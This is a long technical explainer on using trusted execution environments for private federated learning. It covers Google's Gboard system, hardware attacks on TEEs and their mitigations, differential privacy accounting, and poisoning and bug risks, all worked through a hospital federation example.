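The key service checks the root's reference values. The root itself then enforces the last two fields, which are in a section called `config_constraints`.

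This policy covers the training code, unlike the reference values in NVIDIA's FLARE example. The measurements include the container, and the policy contains the training program word for word. Anyone can rebuild the root and worker software from its open-source code and compare the hashes.

The program in the published example also caps privacy loss, with `_MAX_ZCDP = 0.58`, and stops with an error if the training would exceed that limit. An auditor who reads the log therefore knows the maximum that the job could reveal about one phone. The actual loss may be lower, because the operator can choose a stricter setting when the job starts.

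Google signs the policies itself. Eichner and colleagues designed the phones' check so that it could also require an independent auditor's signature, but they wrote in 2025 that the production system did not yet use this option. Without it, Google could log a harmful policy and collect data under it until somebody noticed.

### Restarting after a failure in round 206

Training can take weeks, so machines will sometimes fail partway through. The system has to let the program resume afterward without letting the operator repeat a round and collect a second result.

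Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, releasing a model every ten rounds and saving an encrypted recovery file after every round. Suppose the root fails in the middle of round 206. The program released its last model after round 200, and the key service has a record of the recovery file saved with that release. A new root can resume from the files saved after rounds 200 to 205, but not from any older file.

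If it resumes from round 205, it loses only the unfinished work of round 206. If it resumes from round 200, it repeats five rounds, which wastes time but reveals nothing, because no results from those rounds have left the TEE. If it could resume from round 195, it would reach round 200 again and release a second model for the same round, with fresh noise.

The operator might instead start two roots from round 205 and let both train to round 210. But a root can release a model only by updating the key service's record in the same step. Once the first root does this, the second is working from an outdated record, so its release should fail.

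The operator also can't erase the record and still read the uploads. The key service runs on several TEEs that hold copies of the record and the decryption keys in memory. Restarting them all would erase both, so nobody could read the uploads again.

The decryption keys also expire. If they last 30 days and Google spends six days collecting uploads, the program has 24 days left to finish. This limit is weaker than the others because a TEE has no trusted clock of its own. The key service has to use the time the operator supplies, although it never lets its clock run backwards. If that time is badly wrong, phones detect impossible dates on new keys and stop uploading. But an operator who already had enough data could stop the clock and keep using the old keys.

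### What Google measured

Google compared the two systems on real users' phones. The first comparison trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds, using data from 6,500 phones in each round. Training took 38 days under the earlier system. During that time, 35.5 million phones were available (charging and on Wi-Fi), but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one.

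With the new system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data in about six days, and the program used all of it. Phones rarely failed to finish, because preparing an upload is much less work than training a model. The earlier system had also favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, whereas the new one used the uploads evenly. The six days cover only data collection, but the 38 days include training, so comparing them doesn't show how much faster the new system was overall.

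Having all the data before training starts also reduces the noise needed. With $N$ uploads and $B$ of them in each round, the program can wait about $N/B$ rounds before it uses an upload again. Over $T$ rounds, it uses each upload at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{T \times B}{N} \right\rceil$$

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. For an English model with 11.8 million uploads, 6,500 per round and 5,000 rounds, this gives a gap of about 1,800 rounds and at most three uses. The earlier system could not plan like this because it had to take whichever phones were available. One phone could have taken part eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds.

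Google measures the privacy loss with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which limits how much one phone's data can change the probabilities of different results. A single number, $\rho$, sets the limit, and smaller values give stronger protection. The noise multiplier is the size of the noise relative to the most that one phone can contribute. To reach $\rho = 0.232$ after 5,000 rounds, the earlier system would have needed a multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16, a little over half as much noise.

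The last comparison was a live test of English models, with 3.5 million phones in each group.

| | Model in use | Best model from the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget ($\rho$) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | Two months | Three weeks |
| Typing speed and changes to suggestions | Baseline | No meaningful difference |

Daly and colleagues adjusted the older model's budget so that both figures refer to the same method of adding noise. They describe the new budget as three times smaller, which is correct for $\rho$. The difference looks smaller in terms of ε, the more familiar measure. A standard conversion is

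$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the ε limit doesn't hold. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the value Google used for its earlier Gboard models, the older model has an ε of about 8.3 and the new one about 4.7. That is still a substantial improvement, but it is less than twofold.

The results are good evidence that the system works at scale and that people's typing did not suffer. They are weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that the new models are more accurate, because the live test found no difference in usability and the comparison of noise levels doesn't measure accuracy directly. Google also tested only one training configuration per model.

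Most of the privacy gain came from collecting the data first and planning its use. A company could do the same on an ordinary server, but its users would have to trust the company with what they type. The TEEs are meant to make most of that trust unnecessary.

### What the system doesn't yet do

The largest model that Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-2. In 2024, Google's researchers put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters. They expected server TEEs to raise that limit greatly, which hasn't happened yet. Daly and colleagues write that larger models may need GPUs and faster communication between the root and the workers.

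A related Google system already runs a larger model in TEEs, but only to analyse data. It uses a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to sort transcripts from a voice-recording app by topic, then releases totals with noise added. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the production version runs entirely on CPUs and processes up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. Training is more demanding, so this doesn't show that the keyboard system could train a model of that size.

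The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. The privacy figures above already account for this, but the same amount of noise would give a stronger guarantee if the program hid its selection. Daly and colleagues suggest doing this by shuffling the uploads or having the program request more than it uses.

Some of what happens to the data is also missing from the public log. The operator can load settings, and even secret code that processes each person's data, after the job starts. The mathematical guarantee can still hold if the public program runs the secret code on one person's data at a time and adds the noise afterwards. Eichner and colleagues explain that secret code given many people's data together could replace everyone's contribution with copies of one person's. The noise is large enough to hide one contribution but not thousands of copies of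 it. The public program must also clear the memory between people so that the secret code cannot carry anything over.

These rules limit what Google can learn about one person. But that person can't tell from the rules what Google is trying to learn about its users as a group, because that may depend on the secret part.

Secret code also makes side channels more dangerous. The operator can observe how long a task takes, how large the encrypted files are and which parts of memory a program uses. A malicious function could run longer for people who had typed a certain word, and the noise added later would not hide the delay. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) notes that CVMs leave side channels outside their threat model, so developers have to deal with them. Cheu and colleagues report that Google's system did not yet prevent side channels in 2025, and they also assume that the chip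 maker and the operator do not collude.

Finally, the software that does the check on the phone also comes from Google. Eichner and colleagues publish the code that verifies the evidence, but acknowledge that it has to be built into apps that may be proprietary and impossible for outsiders to rebuild. If Google sent one person a version of the keyboard that skipped the check, nothing on the server would reveal it. An expert could find the change by examining the app on that phone, but few users could.

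### Whether this is still federated learning

In 2019, researchers at a Google workshop agreed on a definition of federated learning that became widely used. It required that "each client's raw data is stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". The new Gboard system doesn't meet this definition, because the encrypted uploads contain the training data themselves.

In their 2024 paper, Daly and colleagues proposed a different definition. It requires that participants keep "full control over their data", including which programs may use the data and how anonymous the results must be. It no longer depends on where the computation happens. The new system is Google's attempt to build federated learning that meets this definition.

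If the TEEs work as intended, the change protects users better than before. Keeping data on the phone never guaranteed privacy, since gradients can reveal information about the data behind them. The first federated systems had no formal anonymity guarantee, and later ones relied on the server's operator to be honest. A Gboard user's data now leave the phone, but anyone can read the program that adds the noise, whereas users previously had no way to find out what the server did with their updates.

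The main argument for keeping the older definition is that a breach would expose less data. A phone that keeps its data can expose only what it sends, whereas an attacker who broke the TEEs in the new system could read what millions of people had typed. The European Union briefing lists a smaller impact from large data breaches among the benefits of federated learning, which it defines by keeping the data decentralised. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) make a similar distinction for messaging apps in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They find AI features less concerning when the features run entirely on the device, and question whether TEEs on a server solve the problem.

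Local storage is also easier to understand, and easier to reverse because people can delete data from their own phones. The 2024 design left it to future work to let a phone withdraw an upload before its key expired. The 2024 paper also set a goal of letting users choose which training jobs their data go to, or let an organisation they trust choose for them. For the Gboard system, Daly and colleagues describe only a choice to opt out of training. This is far from "full control", so the system doesn't fully meet Google's own definition either.

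Another Google system, described in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), combines TEEs with cryptographic secure aggregation. Eichner and colleagues recommend exploring such combinations because TEEs have known weaknesses. Cryptography can hide individual contributions even if a TEE fails, but it works most easily for simple operations such as adding numbers and is much harder to use for training a model on raw text.

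Google's definition usefully lists what a private system should offer, but it makes the term "federated learning" less informative. Someone who hears that a keyboard uses federated learning may reasonably assume that their typing stays on the phone. A company that uses the newer definition should therefore say plainly that the data leave the device, and in what form.

The difference could determine whether the four hospitals can take part. Eichner and colleagues suggest that federations of organisations could be much simpler if they processed all their data centrally in TEEs. But the hospitals in the example are not allowed to hand over their scans, and encrypting the scans first may not change that. Their contract with the company should state where the scans may go and who can release the keys, because the term "federated learning" no longer specifies either.

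## When the hardware's own guarantee fails

All the checks described so far depend on a signature that only a genuine chip should be able to make. Someone who has stolen a chip's signing key can forge a report with the approved measurement, the right nonce and debugging marked as off. The key broker, the hospitals' verifier and the auditor of the training records would all accept it.

### Assumptions behind every check

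*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists what users of AMD's design have to trust: that AMD made the chip without a back door and keeps its root keys secret, that the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that whoever houses the machine will not attack it physically, for example by tampering with its memory. In a cloud, the company that houses the machine usually also runs the host software, so users who distrust that software still have to trust the company's staff not to open the case.

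That assumption is reasonable for the aggregator in the running example, because the cloud provider has its own guards and access controls and little to gain from a tumour model. It is much weaker for the training machines, because each one is on the premises of the hospital it has to keep out.

*Mind the Gap*, from Flashbots, a group that runs TEE services for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that an attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a large data centre or a garage. It gives the example of health institutes that train a model together on patient data as one case where this matters.

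### Attacks that need access to the machine

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines using equipment that costs under $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster: TEE.fail* that those keys also let them pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running programs without any TEE protection. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which a hospital has on its own servers.

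The results for AMD were narrower. The researchers extracted a secret key from a program inside a CVM, but they don't report extracting the chip's attestation key, which AMD keeps in the security processor. Such a leak is still serious for a federation on AMD hardware, because the relay attacks on attested TLS start with a key leaked from a CVM.

In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed a newer, cheaper attack in *DDRop*. It can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD, and forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. The attack device costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access to the server.

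Both manufacturers say that their products do not promise to prevent such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Chuang and colleagues report that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in Intel's existing processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

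Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to the exclusion of physical attacks because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers published this exclusion in advance, and it does little harm to a customer who trusts the data centre. But a company that sends its model weights to a hospital's server room is relying on protection that neither manufacturer offers.

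### Attacks through software alone

Restricting physical access to a server doesn't stop every attack on its hardware. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD processors that required no physical access. It gave a malicious host full access to a CVM's memory and let the host forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw of this kind in some Zen 5 processors and lists firmware fixes. In August, Intel (2026) also released updates for high-severity flaws in the firmware that runs TDX.

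A firmware update cannot repair every leak. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software could extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Because the chip derives its signing key for each firmware version from this secret, anyone who has it can compute the key for every version, including ones the chip has never run. Requiring recent firmware therefore does not stop an attacker who has the secret. Asad and colleagues note that AMD has patched the flaw that started the attack, but the root secret is fixed in the silicon, so a copy stolen before the patch still works. AMD uses a separate intermediate key for each processor family, so a cautious verifier can refuse all certificates issued under Milan's key.

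A host can also learn secrets without breaking the TEE, by watching how a program uses the processor's shared parts. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from CVMs this way. Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* describes the techniques as known and out of scope, and recommends code whose running time doesn't depend on secret values.

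How much a program leaks through its memory access pattern depends partly on what it computes. Plain averaging reads the weights in the same order whatever their values, so it should leak little. A method such as Krum, which picks one participant's update, might reveal which one through the memory it reads next.

### What each response changes

None of the available responses removes trust altogether. Each one replaces an assumption with another that may be easier to accept.

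| Response | Assumption it removes | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing individual machines | Every genuine chip in the world is in safe hands | The endorser keeps accurate records and guards its machines |
| Hosting in a controlled facility | The hospital will not tamper with its own machine | The facility's staff will not tamper with it, and the scans may go there |
| Firmware minimums | Old firmware is sound | New firmware is sound, and the chip's root secret has not leaked |
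| Integrity-only designs | The TEE's memory stays secret | Nobody can change that memory or steal the signing key |
| Chips from several vendors | One vendor's design is sound | The vendors' designs will not fail together, and the operators will not collude |
| Short-lived keys | A key stays secret indefinitely | Clocks and renewal services work |

### Endorsing individual machines

A verifier normally accepts any genuine chip. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, adds a check of the chip's identity. The organisation that manages a machine reads the chip's unique identifier from validated evidence and signs a certificate for it. The verifier makes the usual checks, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. This added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines.

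The comparison works even if the attacker has stolen an attestation key. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its chip, so somebody who extracts a key from their own server cannot pass that server off as one of the cloud provider's machines. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

However, *TEE Anchor* assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the endorsed machines. If a hospital endorsed its own server, the company would learn only that the hospital has the server, which is the original problem. In the example, the company could instead record the identifiers of the four training machines at installation, and the cloud provider could endorse the aggregator's identifier. A key stolen from any other chip would then be useless against this federation, but Hospital 2 could still attack its own chip.

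The hospitals need the aggregator's endorsement at least as much as the company needs its list, because the company holds the certificate that names the aggregator. Without a restriction on chips, the company could buy a vulnerable AMD processor, steal its key and run a fake aggregator that every hospital would accept.

AMD offers registered cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider instead of the chip. This shows whose machine it is, but a federation cannot combine it with a list of approved chips. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements name the owner of each Intel machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) provides no way to revoke a single endorsement directly. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, but Bronk and colleagues advise owners to choose shorter periods and to reset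 a machine's identity when it changes hands. Flashbots warns that if nobody resets a stolen machine, it can keep passing the ownership check until its endorsement expires or the provider revokes it.

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance witness where machines are. *TEE Anchor* describes this as costly, but a federation with five machines could arrange a visit to each. A visit shows only where a machine was that day, so the visitors would also need to seal the case and return to check the seal.

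### Moving the machines or hardening them

Intel advises running servers in secure physical environments and using cloud providers with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025). For the hospitals, this means moving the training machines to a facility that neither they nor the company controls. This would protect the weights most directly, but the scans would have to leave the building, which the hospitals' rules may forbid. A locked cage at the hospital, with a third party holding the key, would keep the scans on site but protect the weights less, because the hospital would still control the building around it.

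If the machines stay where they are, the company can at least require the newest protections. Asad and colleagues explain that recent AMD reports list which security fixes are active, so a verifier can tell a machine that has applied a fix from one that only has newer firmware. The reports also show whether the machine completed a startup check for one kind of memory tampering. AMD sometimes fixes attacks that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for an attack that requires physical access, and the related field of the report.

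These settings block particular attacks but don't make physical access safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* cites a cheap device that evaded a start-up check of this kind, and TEE.fail worked despite an AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host. Intel (2025) says that its optional mode, which checks memory cryptographically, gives additional protection against one family of physical attacks. The mode is worth enabling because the DDRop researchers read a victim's memory and switched on debugging only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement, however, was not limited to the default mode.

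Exclaves, the integrity-only design behind ExclaveFL, are meant to keep training records trustworthy even if the contents of memory leak. DDRop weakens the case for them when an attacker can reach the machine, because it alters what the processor reads from memory.

### Splitting a secret between two vendors

Using processors from several vendors can make the model's weights easier to steal. If two hospitals train on AMD processors and two on Intel's, all four machines hold the same weights, so a thief can attack whichever vendor's processor is easier to break.

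Diversity helps when an attacker has to break both designs to learn anything. For example, the federation could run two aggregators, one on AMD and one on Intel, with different cloud providers. Each hospital $k$ would choose a random number $r_k$ for every weight in its update $u_k$, then send $r_k$ to one aggregator and $u_k - r_k$ to the other. Each aggregator adds up what it receives, and the two totals give the sum of the updates:

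$$\sum_k r_k + \sum_k (u_k - r_k) = \sum_k u_k$$

If hospital 4's change to one weight is 8, the hospital might send 27 to the first aggregator and −19 to the second. Neither number alone reveals the 8, as long as the hospital draws the random numbers from a suitable range and wraps totals around at the range's limit. An attacker who compromised only the AMD machine would see only random numbers. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD, so using two providers matters as much as using two kinds of chip.

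This protects the hospitals' updates but not the company's weights. A training machine needs the whole model in usable form, so the company cannot split it the same way.

### Limiting how long a stolen key works

The federation cannot replace a chip's root secret, but it can change the signing key derived from it by updating the firmware. According to Asad and colleagues, knowing the key for one firmware version doesn't let an attacker compute the key for another. If only the key for version 3 has leaked, the hospital can install version 4, and the company can refuse reports from version 3. If the root secret has leaked, the hospital needs a new processor.

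The parties can set short lifetimes for the keys and certificates they issue themselves. If training takes two weeks, the machines' endorsements could expire after three weeks, and disk keys could be valid for only one run. Expiry limits the damage from an unnoticed theft, but it cannot recover weights the thief has already copied, and a failed renewal can stop training.

### If hospital 2's key leaks

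Suppose someone extracts the attestation key from hospital 2's machine before round four and also has the files the hospital uses to join the federation, which FLARE keeps on an unencrypted drive. They can now run their own program on an ordinary computer and present it as the approved one.

| Party | What it loses | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The weights sent to hospital 2 in every round, the training code on that site's disk, and confidence in its updates and training records | The aggregator's program and the records from the other three sites |
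| Hospital 2 | Its good name, if an outsider submits poisoned updates as its own, and its scans, if the outsider has the encrypted files and its broker accepts the forged report | Scans that have never left its own storage |
| Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 | The secrecy of their combined update, and a model free of poisoned updates | Their scans and individual updates |

The other hospitals' loss is easy to overlook. With TEEs at both ends, hospital 2's staff should never see the averaged model between rounds. With the key, they can read it and subtract their own contribution. Hospital 2 has 3,000 of the 10,000 scans, so if $w$ is the average and $w_2$ is its own result, the weighted average of the other three is

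$$\frac{w - 0.3\,w_2}{0.7}$$

A leak of the aggregator's key would be worse for the hospitals. Anyone who had both the key and the company's certificate could collect all four individual updates and send each hospital a model altered to extract more information. Splitting the updates between aggregators on two vendors' hardware would still keep them secret if the second aggregator was secure.

The five parties can contain a leak at hospital 2 in this order:

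1. **Shut the machine out.** The aggregator closes its connections with hospital 2 and refuses its chip. The company revokes the machine's endorsement and removes its rule from the key broker.
2. **Replace what the machine held.** Hospital 2 gets new certificates, and its next image gets a new disk key. The other sites can keep theirs if no two sites share a key.
3. **Tell AMD.** If AMD revokes the chip's certificate, other federations can reject it too, provided that their verifiers check AMD's revocation list.
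4. **Return to a model from before the leak.** If hospital 2's machine last passed a physical inspection just before round four, the parties should discard everything after round three. The hospitals have to approve the restart explicitly, because their rule of signing each state only once would otherwise block it.
5. **Repair or replace the processor.** The hospital may rejoin with new firmware if only one version's key leaked, or with a new chip if the root secret did.

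The company should assume that the thief has kept every version of the weights sent to hospital 2. Its contract with the hospital can provide for damages, but the company would have to prove who took the key.

The company may not learn of a leak, since a forged report contains nothing unusual. Two simultaneous connections from the same chip would be a warning sign, so the aggregator should log chip identifiers and allow each only one session. A careful thief would avoid this check by switching off the real machine first. The company should therefore decide before the first round whether it could accept the theft of the model at each of the four hospitals, and leave out or relocate any site where it could not.

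## What approved code can still leak or get wrong

Even if no key leaks, the hardware works and every measurement matches, the approved program could still reveal patients' data in its results, learn from false records or contain a bug. The parties could also have approved code they shouldn't have.

### What updates and finished models reveal

A TEE limits who can see an update but doesn't change what the update contains. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gives less reassuring evidence about what updates expose than Valadi and colleagues' tests. It reports that a server that only observed training could recover 94 to 100 percent of the photographs in batches of up to 128. The attack requires a network with a certain kind of first layer and an update computed from a single batch. Hospitals usually train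 for many steps before sending an update, and *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that this makes reconstruction much harder.

The finished model needs separate protection because the company is entitled to receive it. In a membership inference attack, someone who can query a model tries to work out whether it was trained on a particular person's record. If every scan in the training data came from a tumour patient, knowing that a person's scan was included would be enough to reveal their diagnosis.

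Researchers have not comprehensively studied how much medical models memorise, according to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). A later audit, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), tested a model trained on electronic health records. The model reconstructed the histories of patients it had never seen about as well as those of its training patients, which suggests that it relied on general medical patterns. The auditors then gave patients random labels that medical knowledge could not predict and trained the model on them. The model retained these labels weakly, and the effect was visible only across the whole group. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only one model and a limited set of attacks.

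### Limiting the leak with clipping and noise

Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model, then adds noise to hide the change that remains. Ge and colleagues give the standard method for one step:

$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\Big(1,\, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big), \qquad \tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar{g}_i + z\Big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient from scan $i$, $B$ is the number of scans in the batch, and $C$ is the maximum gradient length the program allows. The noise $z$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$.

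For example, with $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, suppose four scans give gradients of 0.3, −0.4, 0.6 and 5 for a single weight. Clipping cuts the 5 to 1, so the sum is 1.5 instead of 5.5. Without the fourth scan, it would be 0.5. If the noise is −1.2, the noisy sum is 0.3, which the program divides by four. Someone who saw the noisy sum could not tell whether the sum before noise was 1.5 or 0.5, because the noise required in each case, −1.2 or −0.2, is well within the usual range.

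With only four scans, the noise also hides anything useful. In a batch of 2,000, the patterns that many scans share add up while the noise stays the same size. However, clipping shrinks unusual gradients most, and these may come from rare tumours.

Each step reveals a little more, so the program keeps a running total of the privacy loss, which it can report as ε. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, explain how this limits membership inference:

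$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta$$

TPR is the share of members that an attacker identifies, and FPR is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. The table shows this limit for an attacker with an FPR of 1 percent. The last column shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Ge and colleagues' image classifier at each budget.

| ε | Most members the attacker could identify | Accuracy |
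|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 55% | 65.8% |
| 8 | Practically all | 72.2% |
| No differential privacy | All | 92.4% |

Real attacks achieve much less than these limits. One attack on the unprotected classifier identified 1.14 percent of members while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of non-members. At ε = 2, it identified 0.09 percent of members, no better than guessing.

If the measurement covers the settings, attestation can confirm that the program contains the approved clipping and noise code and stops at an agreed privacy budget, as Google's keyboard policy does. It can't determine whether that budget is small enough. The hospitals have to decide that, because a smaller budget gives patients more privacy but makes the tumour model less accurate. They also have to decide whether the budget protects each scan or each patient. If the program clips each scan separately, a patient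 with five scans has weaker protection than a patient with one.

### Certifying private training on an untrusted GPU

Ge and colleagues' September 2026 design, outlined earlier, lets a hospital whose GPU has no TEE produce evidence that it added the noise. In each step, the GPU and the processor's TEE divide the work as follows:

1. The GPU computes the gradients for a batch, clips and averages them, and sends the average to the TEE.
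2. The TEE rejects any average longer than $C$, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.
3. The TEE secretly decides whether to check this step. With the main setting, it recomputes the average for about one step in ten.
4. The TEE releases the random seed for the noise. The GPU has already committed to its average, so it cannot choose one that cancels the noise. Both sides then update their copies of the model.

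The checks run in the background, and the TEE issues a certificate only when all of them have passed. If a trainer forges $M$ steps and the TEE checks each with probability $p$, the chance of detection is

$$1 - (1-p)^M$$

If the trusted execution environment (TEE) rechecks each training step with probability $p = 0.1$, it has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 forged steps, but only a 10 percent chance of catching a single forged step. GPUs and CPUs also round numbers differently, so the TEE has to accept small differences between its results and the trainer's. It keeps a running total of these differences, which limits how much cheating a trainer can hide among them.

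For language models, raising the share of checked steps from 10 to 15 percent roughly doubled the highest overhead, to 30 percent. But those tests involved training only a small set of added weights. The hospitals train a whole image model, so the CIFAR-10 test is a better guide. In that test, checking 2 percent of steps added 13 percent overhead, and checking 5 percent added 31 percent. At the 2 percent rate, a trainer who forged 50 steps would escape detection more than a third of the time. The TEE also needed 64 virtual processors and 512 gigabytes of memory to check one GPU's work.

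The design tolerates occasional cheating on the assumption that the trainer wants a more accurate model. Forging up to 50 steps improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on most tasks and by 2.3 points on one, and it did not measurably help membership inference. A trainer who wanted to expose one person could do far more damage. In the worst case, forging $M$ of $T$ steps on a dataset of $N$ records raises ε to ε′:

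$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2 - 1)}$$

Ge and colleagues write that this factor can reach hundreds in practice. Their CIFAR-10 settings, with 40,000 images and 5,000 steps, give a factor of about 1,100 for a single forged step, which leaves no meaningful guarantee. The certificate is therefore good evidence that a trainer didn't skip noise to gain accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the model meets its stated ε.

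That may be enough for the hospitals, because a hospital would cheat mainly to improve accuracy. Someone there who wanted to expose a patient wouldn't need to cheat, since they already have the patient's scans.

### False records in approved code

Approved training code learns from a fabricated scan just as it does from a real one. In a label-flipping attack, a participant changes the labels in its training data, for example by marking tumours as healthy tissue. A participant can also plant a backdoor, like those in the Sentinel tests. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, note that a backdoor hardly affects performance on ordinary images, so normal testing can miss it.

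Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme updates, such as the median. Suppose three hospitals change a weight by 2, 4 and 6 thousandths, and a fourth sends a change of 800 thousandths. The average is 203 thousandths, but the median is 5. Robust aggregation works if honest updates resemble each other and dishonest ones stand out. If the fourth hospital treats only children, its honest update may look like an attack. Zhang and colleagues, who built Sentinel, warn that such filters can discard honest updates from unusual data and accept carefully disguised malicious ones.

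Another approach is to check the data before training. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this for water plants that jointly train a cyberattack detector. Physical laws link a plant's sensor readings. For example, the level in a tank must match the water flowing in and out, and a running pump must move water. The system learns such rules from clean records and rejects a batch of data if more than 1 percent of its rows break them.

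The check accepted all 25 sets of honest data. Four of the seven aggregation rules tested accepted between 73 and 100 percent of the updates trained on physically impossible data. In another test, three of ten plants tried to teach the detector to ignore certain attacks, and adjusted their false data to fit the check's rules. The adjustment distorted the attack patterns, which reduced the damage by 55 percent. Rejecting the batches that still broke the rules increased the reduction to 78 percent. With a smaller set of rules, rejection added no significant benefit, so the protection depends on how thoroughly sensors cover the plant.

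A plant can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its data pass a check without revealing the data. Its computer took 12 seconds to produce a proof about 32 rows chosen at random from 1,024. However, the proof doesn't show that the plant trained on the batch it checked. A federation could fix this by running the check as an attested task and requiring the check and training records to contain the same dataset commitment. Both methods exist, but nobody has tested them together.

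An approved program can detect only some errors in brain scan data. It could check that each scan has the right dimensions, that no scan appears twice and that the marked tumour lies inside the brain, but a scan whose tumour the radiologist missed would pass all these checks. A dataset commitment wouldn't catch the error either. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its design, which hashes the dataset inside a TEE.

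Robust aggregation and data checks can reveal anomalies or inconsistencies, but neither can establish that a record is true. The hospitals could have a second, outside radiologist review a random sample of each hospital's scans on site.

### Faults in the approved software

NVIDIA lists four risks that remain in FLARE even with confidential computing. The table shows which of them a matching measurement rules out.

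| Remaining risk | Does a matching measurement rule it out? | What the parties can add |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds code before the machine starts | Yes, if the measurement extends to the training program | A measured root hash for the program's disk |
| The application has a bug, a backdoor or a malicious software update | No, if the fault is in the approved image | Independent review and tests before each approval |
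| The program writes checkpoints to the host's disk | No, if the approved code does this | Encrypted storage and a search for stray copies |
| Timing, power use or other side channels reveal data | No | Code whose timing and memory access don't depend on secrets |

A harmful library is especially easy to overlook. For example, a library used by the training program might save crash reports, including the contents of memory, to an unencrypted drive, so a single crash would expose the company's weights.

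The parties can look for such leaks before they approve an image. They could run it with fake scans and weights that contain recognisable patterns, make it crash, and search every log, unencrypted drive and outgoing connection for those patterns. This should find accidental copies, but malicious code could disguise the data or leak it only after real training begins.

Privacy code should have its own tests, because a program can appear to work normally even when its noise is faulty. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. One function in SmartNoise cleaned the data but then used the original version. A setting in Synthcity could reduce the noise to zero. Opacus, a library for training neural networks, used the exact number of records in its calculations, which can leak information when the dataset is small. Someone had reported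 a similar problem more than two years earlier. The researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

One method for finding privacy leaks runs the program on two datasets that differ by one record and makes the noisy steps return the same results both times. If the program then behaves differently, private data has affected a part that should not depend on it. The method also checks whether one record can change the input to a noisy step by more than the program assumes. It needs few enough resources for a hospital to include it in its review.

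Cebere and colleagues point out that cryptographic proofs of execution show only that a program follows its intended algorithm, which may not provide the privacy its designers claim. Attestation has the same limitation.

### Whether the parties should have agreed

Attestation checks that the approved code is running, not whether the parties should have approved it. If the five parties approved a program that predicts which patients will be expensive to treat, the measurements would match just as they do for the tumour model. Once the company had the finished model, it could sell it to an insurer. The parties could prevent this by keeping the model in a TEE that permits only certain uses, but they would have to decide which uses to allow.

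The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025), which is not an official policy position, states that keeping data local doesn't exempt anyone from data protection law. Each hospital still needs a valid legal basis for training on its patients' scans. It must also tell patients how it uses their data, and use no more data than it needs.

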